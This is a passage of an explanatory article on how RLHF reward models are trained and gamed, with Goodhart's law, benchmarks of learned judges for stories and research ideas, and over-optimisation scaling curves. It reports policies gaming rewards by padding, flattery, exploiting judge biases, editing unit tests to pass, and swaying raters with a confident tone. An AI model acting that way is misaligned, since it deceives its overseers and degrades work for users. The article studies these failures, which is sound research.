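# Gaming of learned models of human judgement, and whether periodic human feedback can hold it off

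## How a model of human judgement is trained, optimised against and refreshed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, towards goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as writing a good short story or proposing a promising research idea. Developers collect judgements from people, train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The system being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are pieces of text. *Raters* are the people whose judgements are used in training or evaluation.

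A reward model makes the method practical because it can score far more outputs than human raters could read. But it only approximates their judgement, and a policy trained hard enough against it finds outputs that score well but that people do not value. Developers usually respond with a *refresh*, in which they collect new judgements on the policy's current outputs and fit the reward model again. RLHF repeated over several refreshes is called *iterated RLHF*. Whether refreshing ends the gaming or only postpones it depends on how the reward model's approximation goes wrong, which depends on how developers build the model.

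### From a rater's choice to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians of the same title, describe the usual sequence of work. Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are good responses that people wrote. They next train the reward model and then optimise the policy. Demonstrations alone are not enough, because qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct response to imitate, and because most people find it easier to choose between two texts than to write an ideal one.

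A prompt from a lecture on preference data shows what such a choice looks like. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, asked two language models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem comes in rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser and plays on the idea that a fish with three seconds of memory finds every lap of the bowl new. No fact settles which is better. A rater reads both and picks one, and the two poems together with the rater's label make a *preference pair*. (In training, both poems would normally come from the policy itself or from an earlier version of it.)

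Some developers also ask raters how strongly they prefer one response. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards the difference between a rater who barely preferred the couplets and one who loathed the other poem.

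The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns these records into scores. It gives every output *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*) and assumes that the chance of one output winning depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the poems have equal scores, each wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring poem a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the pairs. Suppose the couplets currently score 1 point above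 the looser poem. If the rater chose the couplets, the loss on that pair is 0.31 and the fit hardly changes. If the rater chose the looser poem, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the gap is nearly three times as large.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 4 on its own therefore doesn't indicate quality. The gap between two scores also doesn't show whether raters disagreed or made mistakes. If 70% of raters prefer the couplets, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85, and it would be the same if all of them preferred the couplets but 30% of their clicks were slips. The formula also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, though Lambert notes that judgements of complicated things can be circular.

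A model of human judgement can be gamed because of how it scores features of the text. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features, fitted by logistic regression on the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected output. If the chosen texts in the data tended to be longer, length gets a positive weight, whatever the raters' reasons, and that weight also applies to lengths the raters never saw. A large neural network computes much richer features than length, but it still has to combine tone, format, length, honesty and taste into one number.

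Instead of training a reward model, developers can prompt a general language model, called an *LLM judge*, to score the outputs. This saves the cost of collecting labels, but the scores are subject to whatever biases the judge already has.

### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, which samples *n* poems from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates them. For each of many prompts, the policy writes a poem, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes outputs that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

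To keep track of how far the policy has moved, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or *KL distance*, between the trained policy π and the policy it started from, π_ref:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The distance is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. At a distance of 2 nats, the trained policy's outputs are typically about seven times as probable under it as under the starting policy. For best-of-n, the distance has a closed form, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to put both methods on one axis. Picking the best of 4 samples gives a distance of 0.64 nats and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, so best-of-n needs many samples to move far from the starting policy.

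Reinforcement learning has no such natural brake. Developers therefore often subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the reason for it: without the penalty, the policy may drift too far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes each output's starting probability, multiplies it by *e* to the power *r*/τ, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With τ = 1, a poem that scores 2 points above another gains a factor of 7.4 on it. With τ = 0.5 the factor is about 55.

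Under this solution, the penalty protects against outputs that the starting policy would almost never write, because they need an enormous score to become common. It does not protect against padding or a flattering tone, which the starting policy already produces now and then, so a modest overvaluation is enough to make them the norm. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that KL distance is a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimised, because a policy can move a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

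### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described the principle behind this failure in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

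In RLHF the measure is the *proxy reward*, the score that training raises. It should track the *gold reward*, which is people's actual judgement or, in simulations, the judgement of a larger model that stands in for people. *Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Researchers have measured this pattern. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets higher scores on new prompts too, but the gold reward still falls.

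Goodhart's law, as usually quoted, gives no mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They imagine someone who has a true goal but can see only a metric, and who selects the states of the world in which that metric is high.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. Suppose a story's score is its quality plus an independent error, and the error happens to favour semicolons. The top-scoring story out of a hundred then ranks first partly for its quality and partly for its semicolons. Gao and colleagues show that when quality *X* and error *Z* are both normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average, Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)) points of quality. If the error has half the variance of the quality, a story that scores 3 points above average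 is, on average, 2 points better than average. Every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, since anyone with an estimate of the noise can discount for it. It is also the mildest variant because quality still rises with the score, so some other mechanism must explain why quality falls.

The most likely cause is *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation carries the outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example. If longer answers were always better among the examples that raters compared, the reward model scores longer answers higher without limit, and optimisation keeps lengthening the policy's answers past the point where length helps. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the reward model fits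 a straight line to a relationship that was always curved, but too slightly to notice over the range in the data. In the other, the relationship changes abruptly, as it would at the length where readers start skimming. Performance on ordinary outputs gives little warning of either.

*Causal* Goodhart can occur without extreme values. Raters like informative answers, which tend to be long, so length and approval are correlated in the data because they share a cause. A policy that pads a 100-word answer to 150 words raises the score without adding information, even though the new length is well within the range the raters saw.

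In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent manipulates the metric in pursuit of its own goal. For example, a policy might learn to tell which evaluator is scoring it, and write in a scholarly tone because that evaluator overlooks errors in scholarly prose. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models in their study were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

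These mechanisms differ in how much damage they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends on the tail of the distribution of the error, meaning the gap between goal and measure. If very large errors are vanishingly rare, selecting harder may do no harm. But if the tail is long, strong enough selection ends up choosing outputs for their errors, and further optimisation becomes useless or even harmful for the goal. Nothing guarantees a short tail when a neural network scores text unlike anything in its training data.

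### Over-optimisation as one kind of reward hacking

Gao and colleagues treat over-optimisation of a reward model as a special case of *reward hacking*, which is any behaviour that raises a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits. The policy may amplify surface features such as length, flattery or formatting, produce reasoning that looks sound but had no part in reaching the answer, exploit a judge's known weaknesses, or tamper with the evaluation system. In their account, padding, flattery and fabricated reasoning are separate strategies that together make up over-optimisation.

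Tampering is most familiar from programming, where the reward often comes from *unit tests*, short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right results. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes training on such checkable rewards as the same loop with a different reward. A policy with access to the test files can edit a test so that it always passes. It can also write code that passes the tests but fails on everything else. Checkable rewards can therefore be gamed too. Wang and colleagues also stress that these rewards are narrow, since a checker that tests only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a derivation.

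Still, the two sorts of gaming call for different repairs. When a policy edits a test, a developer can spot the edit by reading the change, and can check independently whether the program works. The developer can then lock the test files or add tests for the missing cases. These repairs are not available for a story. An *exploit* of a model of taste is a feature that the reward model overvalues and the policy learns to produce. Readers often enjoy such a feature in moderation, and the only way to find out how much is too much is to ask them, so the standard repair for a learned reward is to collect more human judgements.

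### Three meanings of drift

How much new human judgements can repair depends on what has changed. Lambert describes a policy "drifting" from the model it started as, and elsewhere describes preferences that "drift during and after labeling". These are separate problems, and a third matters at least as much as either.

Refreshing works best when the reward model and the raters' tastes have not changed but the policy's outputs have moved outside the range the reward model was trained on. This is extremal Goodhart. If the training pairs contained goldfish poems of eight to twenty lines and the policy now writes ninety, the reward model lacks data on how people judge a ninety-line goldfish poem, and a refresh supplies it. A refresh also corrects causal errors, provided the new pairs include padded and unpadded answers with the same content. The repair covers the kinds of outputs the policy produces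 now but gives little assurance about those it will produce next.

People's standards can also change. A twist that pleased readers in the first story may bore them in the hundredth, so a reward model fitted to their first reactions would become outdated even if the policy never changed. New labels can fix this too, but only if they outweigh the old ones. A reward model fitted equally to both learns an average of the old and new tastes, which may not match anyone's. The need for a refresh here grows with time, whereas in the previous case it grows with the amount of training.

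In the remaining case, the policy learns to sway the raters. A confident tone, for instance, makes an error harder to spot, so the rater prefers the confident answer and the label is wrong. Gao and colleagues treat this mismatch between the labels and what people intend as a second source of over-optimisation, which their set-up leaves out. A refresh with the same raters under the same conditions cannot repair it, because it collects more of the mistaken labels and makes the reward model better at predicting the mistake. Changing how answers are judged might help, for example by allowing more time per answer, using raters who know the subject, or providing tools for checking claims.

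### One refresh, step by step

Gao and colleagues write that developers periodically train a new reward model on fresh human feedback to limit over-optimisation. For the goldfish prompt, one round goes as follows.

1. Developers pause training and sample from the policy as it now stands, two or more poems per prompt, over a range of prompts.
2. Raters compare the poems. They may work from the old instructions or from revised ones that mention faults somebody has noticed in the meantime.
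3. Developers set some of the new pairs aside for testing and decide what to do with the old pairs. Keeping them preserves what the reward model had already learned about ordinary poems. Dropping them gives more weight to current outputs and current taste.
4. They fit the reward model again, either from scratch or starting from its previous parameters, and check on the pairs they set aside whether it now agrees with the raters about the policy's recent work.
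5. They resume optimisation against the new reward model. The policy can carry on from where it was or go back to its original starting point, and developers can measure the KL penalty from either.

For an LLM judge, the equivalent of the fourth step is to rewrite its instructions or replace it, because there is nothing to refit.

The first step can miss an exploit that appears in every output. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a pair of outputs gives information about a feature only if they differ in it. Suppose the policy has come to end every goldfish poem with an ocean in the fish's heart. Both poems in each new pair then have that ending, so the raters choose on other grounds, and the refitted reward model may overvalue oceans as much as before. To expose such an exploit, developers have to pair current outputs with some that lack it, such as poems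 from an earlier version of the policy.

Cost limits how often anyone can do all this. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as worth about 500,000 dollars and delivered in several batches, with much of the early data thrown away while the buyer and supplier settle what they want. The policy also keeps changing after the new labels arrive. Wang and colleagues call the repeated cycle of repair and further training "co-adaptation", because each improved evaluator becomes the policy's next optimisation target. The same optimisation that produced the old exploit may then produce another in a part of the new reward model that the latest labels did not cover.

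## How closely learned judges match human taste in stories and research ideas

New human feedback is used to repair a reward model after a policy has begun to game it. How much repair the model needs depends partly on how well it matched people's taste to begin with. The usual check is to keep some preference pairs out of training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the output people chose. Random guessing would score 50%, and even a perfect model of taste would score below 100% because people disagree about stories and research ideas.

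### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose 70% of readers prefer one story to another, and the label on that pair comes from a single reader picked at random. A perfect model of readers' taste always picks the more popular story, so it matches the label 70% of the time. No model can do better without information about the particular reader. Two readers picked at random agree only 58% of the time, because both choose the more popular story 49% of the time and both choose the other 9% of the time. A model can therefore agree with readers more often than they agree with each other, without having better taste than they do.

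More raters per label raise the ceiling. If the label is the majority vote of three such readers, a perfect model matches it 78% of the time, and with eleven readers 92%. For labels from single raters, the ceiling follows roughly from how often two raters agree. If they agree on a share *a* of pairs, it lies between *a* and

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is at the bottom of this range when raters all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. It is at the top when they split in the same proportion on every pair.

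In *TasteBench* (2026), untrained tasters rated food products. The median taster ranked two products in the same order as the rest of the panel's average 65% of the time. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 82.5% by splitting the panel in half and comparing the two halves' rankings. Their best model reached 68.3%, which is about as good as a panel of two tasters and 14 points below the ceiling.

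Agreement about research ideas can be lower still. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three annotators compared each pair of proposals and could call a tie. They were unanimous on only 6.7% to 11.7% of pairs, depending on the comparison. Three people answering "first", "second" or "tie" at random would be unanimous on 11%. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-written ideas from 105 computer science researchers. When two or more researchers judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half votes.

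Such noisy votes can still produce a stable ranking. When Chen and colleagues recomputed their ranking of AI systems using random halves of the researchers, the results correlated 0.98 on average with the full ranking. Disagreement limits a model's score on individual pairs much more than it limits what the model can learn from thousands of pairs.

### Stories

For fiction, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, where users post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The votes yielded 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing, and every test story was posted after the training stories.

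A story's vote count depends on more than its quality. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the team kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. Longer stories still won 65% of those pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. To test whether these filters mattered, they trained small reward models on less filtered data. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%, despite nine times as many pairs. Without the length balancing, it levelled off at 70%, and the reward model picked the longer story in most cases, which a policy trained against it could exploit by writing longer stories.

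With the full filtering, the best reward models agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73%, and small open models agreed on 56% to 60%. These models predict the taste of one forum, whose users skew male, educated and middle-aged, according to surveys that Fein and colleagues cite. The team read 50 pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline.

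In a further test on new material, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six crowd-workers in the US and UK compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 people judging each one. They preferred the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41% of the time.

The fall from 78% to 57% is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Language models had written the stories, the readers were no longer Reddit users, and the 57% counts individual choices, for which the highest possible agreement is lower than for pooled votes. If readers split 57 to 41 on every pair, the reward model's choice would have matched the majority each time. But readers were still not far from evenly split on the easiest comparison available, the top of 64 stories against the bottom. People judged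 the stories in that test, whereas *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) measures story quality with a small reward model trained on the LitBench pairs, so its scores are predictions of what Reddit users would prefer.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research community M-A-P, tests whether reward models can judge taste once easier signals are removed. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, from poems to advertising copy, written by twenty language models. The team discarded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the two texts' scores differed by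 at least a point, and the texts were not too different in length.

Four standard reward models, which output a single number, averaged 52.7% accuracy, and fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The best result, 81.8% on the English pairs, came from a *generative* reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the best model's result. On LitBench, written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%.

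The near-chance average is weaker evidence than it seems about whether a reward model can learn taste. The team tested existing models as released, including one made for scoring mathematics, whereas Fein and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of stories from the forum they tested on. One of the four standard models got 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, too far above 50% to be luck. Two others have almost identical English scores in every genre, which suggests a copying error. The length matching is also loose, since the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Even so, a developer who optimised stories against a general-purpose reward model would probably be using a signal that reflects little literary taste.

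Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes its writing more predictable, meaning that a language model assigns each successive word a higher probability. If post-training also made models favour predictable writing, using them as judges would reward the blandness that training had already produced. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of post-training. At every stage, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

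The trained models' stories became more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, they were 7% to 9% less surprising per word fragment for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. But by the best estimates, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable of two stories as the better one. The test used only ten prompts, so a shift of up to about 5 points can't be ruled out on the pairs that differed most.

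Other biases did get worse. When asked which story was more creative, judges in both families gave more weight after training to length and to the order in which the stories appeared. One Zephyr judge, asked to pick the more creative of a story and the same words in random order, chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, but when asked which was *better*, it chose the real story 88% of the time. A developer who used this judge to reward creativity could end up rewarding scrambled text. Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment had no human ratings, so it shows how the judges' preferences changed but not how well they match readers' preferences.

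### Research ideas

In building *TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) put most of their effort into getting labels that researchers could agree on. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 motivating questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

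Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time. By the formula above, no model could match an individual researcher on more than about 62% of such pairs. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements made with "strong" confidence. Some disputes had been about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 comparisons, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time. On the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

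The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right, and most others were indistinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The models also worked without the discussion that the researchers had. One clear cause of error was that they dwelt on how well a proposal answered its motivating question, although both they and the raters had been instructed not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A policy rewarded by such a judge could raise its score by echoing the question.

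Baig and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these judges, so there are no optimised proposals to assess. Training one would also require the judge to rank the many pairs that the filtering removed, and the researchers agreed on those pairs only slightly more often than chance.

A judge can give scores close to human scores on average and still rank the items wrongly. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI judges with a human panel on research proposals. GPT-4.1's scores were almost as close to the panel's as a single reviewer's were, but it was worse than the reviewer at ranking proposals for the same question. Its Kendall's tau with the panel, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.42, against 0.57 for the reviewer. This matters for reinforcement learning, which depends on the ranking of outputs for the same prompt.

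Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of raters' judgements. From 2.1 million preprints they built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained a model called Scientific Judge to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them and pick the more cited paper. The best version was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. A pair counted as right only if the model picked the more cited paper whichever order the two were shown in, so random guessing would score 25%.

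This ability carried over to new material. The model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions got the higher review scores. Training also helped on pairs matched for author and institution, and on pairs matched for topic, so the improvement did not come only from recognising famous laboratories or fashionable subjects. Still, citations are a proxy for scientific value, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few at first.

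They then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge, with 77.3% accuracy, as the reward model for a policy called Scientific Thinker. Given a recent paper, the policy writes several follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. After training, the larger policy's ideas beat those of the untrained policy in 81.5% of 200 cases.

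Three language models decided those 200 cases by majority vote. No researcher compared the ideas, and nobody carried them out. In a control experiment, the team replaced Scientific Judge with the same model before its citation training, and the policy still won 73.0% of the time. About three quarters of the improvement over an even split therefore did not require citation data. The policy may have learned to propose better research, or it may have learned to write abstracts that language models in general rate highly, and votes from language models cannot show which. Scientific Judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, whereas Scientific Thinker writes abstracts for research that nobody has done, so nothing limits how promising they can sound.

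An average of many people's tastes may also match few of their individual tastes. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis of 115 people who voted on a public site for comparing chatbots. Rankings fitted to each voter separately had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking, although another way of computing the individual rankings gave 0.43. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a separate reward model for each rater. Two PhD researchers each gave 2,000 ideas one overall rating on a five-point scale. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same ideas from 0 to 100 on each of several criteria, and the team added up the scores. In this design, how consistently one person would rate the same ideas twice limits how closely a model can match that person, rather than disagreement between raters.

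Each reward model ordered its own rater's held-out pairs correctly 77% to 92% of the time, with the two people at 77% and 80%. These figures are slightly flattering, because the team used the same held-out ideas to decide which version of each reward model to keep. How well each model predicted the *other* raters is more telling:

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy for Gemini | Accuracy for Haiku | Accuracy for PhD 1 | Accuracy for PhD 2 |
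|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's ratings | 92% | 91% | 60% | 53% |
| Haiku's ratings | 91% | 92% | 54% | 46% |
| PhD 1's ratings | 71% | 72% | 77% | 75% |
| PhD 2's ratings | 60% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

Gemini and Haiku had nearly the same taste, and the two people also agreed with each other, though less closely. But a reward model that had learned Haiku's taste predicted the second researcher's worse than chance. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the people and the language models scored the ideas. Even so, it is a reason to treat approval by another language model as weaker evidence than approval by a person. If the models share a taste that people lack, a policy that exploits it will get approval from every model on the panel.

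Gu and colleagues then froze each reward model and trained a small policy against it, with no further ratings. Each of the two researchers compared ideas from their own policy with GPT-4.1's. One preferred the policy's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce a combined score of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by then. The language models judged their own policies in the same way and preferred the policies' ideas in 57% to 68% of 76 pairs each.

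### Why test accuracy does not show resistance to optimisation

A fixed test set contains ordinary outputs, so it has few of the unusual ones that optimisation searches for. Suppose one story in a thousand has a narrator who turns out to be dead, and a reward model overvalues that feature by 5 points. In a test set the size of LitBench's, about five of the 2,480 pairs would include such a story. If the reward model got all five wrong, its accuracy would fall by 0.2 percentage points, a drop too small to notice.

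Suppose we optimise a policy against that reward model with the KL penalty at τ = 1, and the stories otherwise score alike. Each story with a dead narrator becomes *e*⁵, or about 148, times as probable relative to the rest, so the share of stories with one rises from one in a thousand to about one in eight. With a weaker penalty of τ = 0.5, the share is 96%, even though the reward model and its test accuracy are unchanged.

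Accuracy also ignores the size of each error. A pair counts as one mistake whether the reward model overrates the worse story by a tenth of a point or by ten points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the damage from optimisation depends on how common very large errors are, and accuracy doesn't measure that.

TIGER used two other models alongside the reward model to shape its policies. One rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording would not raise its score. The other deducted points for invented claims, lack of novelty, infeasibility, insignificance and incoherence. There was no KL penalty. Gu and colleagues retrained the policy for GPT-5.6 Terra without these deductions, but kept the rewriting and the limits on format and length. Terra preferred the full system's ideas to the retrained policy's in 69 of 76 pairs. A policy trained with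 the deductions but without any model of Terra's taste did better, losing to the full system in 51 of 76 pairs.

The reward model in that experiment learned from Terra's judgements and ordered 77% of Terra's held-out pairs correctly. Terra was also the final judge, so neither a change of rater nor a difference between people and machines can explain the result. The result does not prove over-optimisation in the strict sense, because Terra compared the stripped-down policy with the full system, not with the policy before training. Still, 77% accuracy was not enough to make the taste score safe to optimise without the other checks. Similarly, in fiction, a policy trained against a LitBench reward model found exploits that the reward model had missed.

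A more informative test is to show optimised outputs to the people whose taste the model is meant to predict. The LitBench team did this with the best and worst of 64 stories, and the TIGER team did it with 60 human comparisons. Each test covered only one amount of optimisation. To find the point at which a rising score stops bringing better work, the test has to be repeated as the optimisation proceeds.

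## The over-optimisation curve and what it predicts about refreshing

Measuring quality repeatedly during optimisation would take an enormous number of human judgements, because the differences between neighbouring points are small. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of the raters. Their measurements produced the field's standard picture of over-optimisation and a formula for how much a series of refreshes should help.

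### A simulated rater

The stand-in was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. Gao and colleagues defined its score as the gold reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, without any further labels, and tracked the proxy and gold rewards as the policy changed.

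They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.74 therefore means the answers scored 0.74 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of *n* answers, a small proxy chose the one it scored highest. Out of ten, it chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, slightly above the sponge's, so the gold model also scores riddles imperfectly. Results on a single question are this erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

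### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plot the gold reward *R* against *d*, the square root of the KL distance. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

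The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows and reverses. Each method has its own α and β.

The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola. It peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), where *R* equals β*d*, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that zero, the policy's answers score worse on the gold standard than they did before training, even though the proxy reward has kept rising.

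Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000. When they later extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000, the formula predicted the new results well. The slope of the reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as *d* approaches zero, so the formula is probably wrong for very small distances. They kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

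A given *d* also represents different amounts of optimisation for the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance to produce the same improvement or damage. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" relates the coefficients α and β to the variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. The proxy reward rises roughly in a straight line with *d*, and α is smaller than the slope of that line. The paper interprets the gap as regressional Goodhart, in which part of the optimisation goes into selecting noise, though causal errors would look similar. It attributes β, which makes the gold reward fall, mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's outputs leave the range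 the proxy learned from.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β shrank smoothly for both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by delaying and slowing the fall.

More data also helped, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more labels, and larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times left the gold reward unchanged, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. This suggests that refreshing with a small batch of new labels may achieve little unless developers combine it with the old ones, though the threshold may differ for newer models.

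Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They thought a policy of 6 billion parameters might exploit the proxy sooner than one of 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL distance for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, having started from better answers. They compared only these two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

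The KL penalty had no measurable benefit over stopping training earlier. At a given KL distance, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold reward, but the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Theory also gives a reason not to treat a small KL distance as proof of safety. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines reward errors with a *heavy tail*, where the probability of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential in *x*. With such errors, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward while staying very close to where it started. Suppose one output in a million is overrated by at least 1,000 points. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises its average score by about a point, with a KL distance of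 only 0.006 nats. If one output in a trillion is overrated by a million points, the policy can gain the same point with a KL distance of about 0.00001 nats.

### The predicted gain from refreshing

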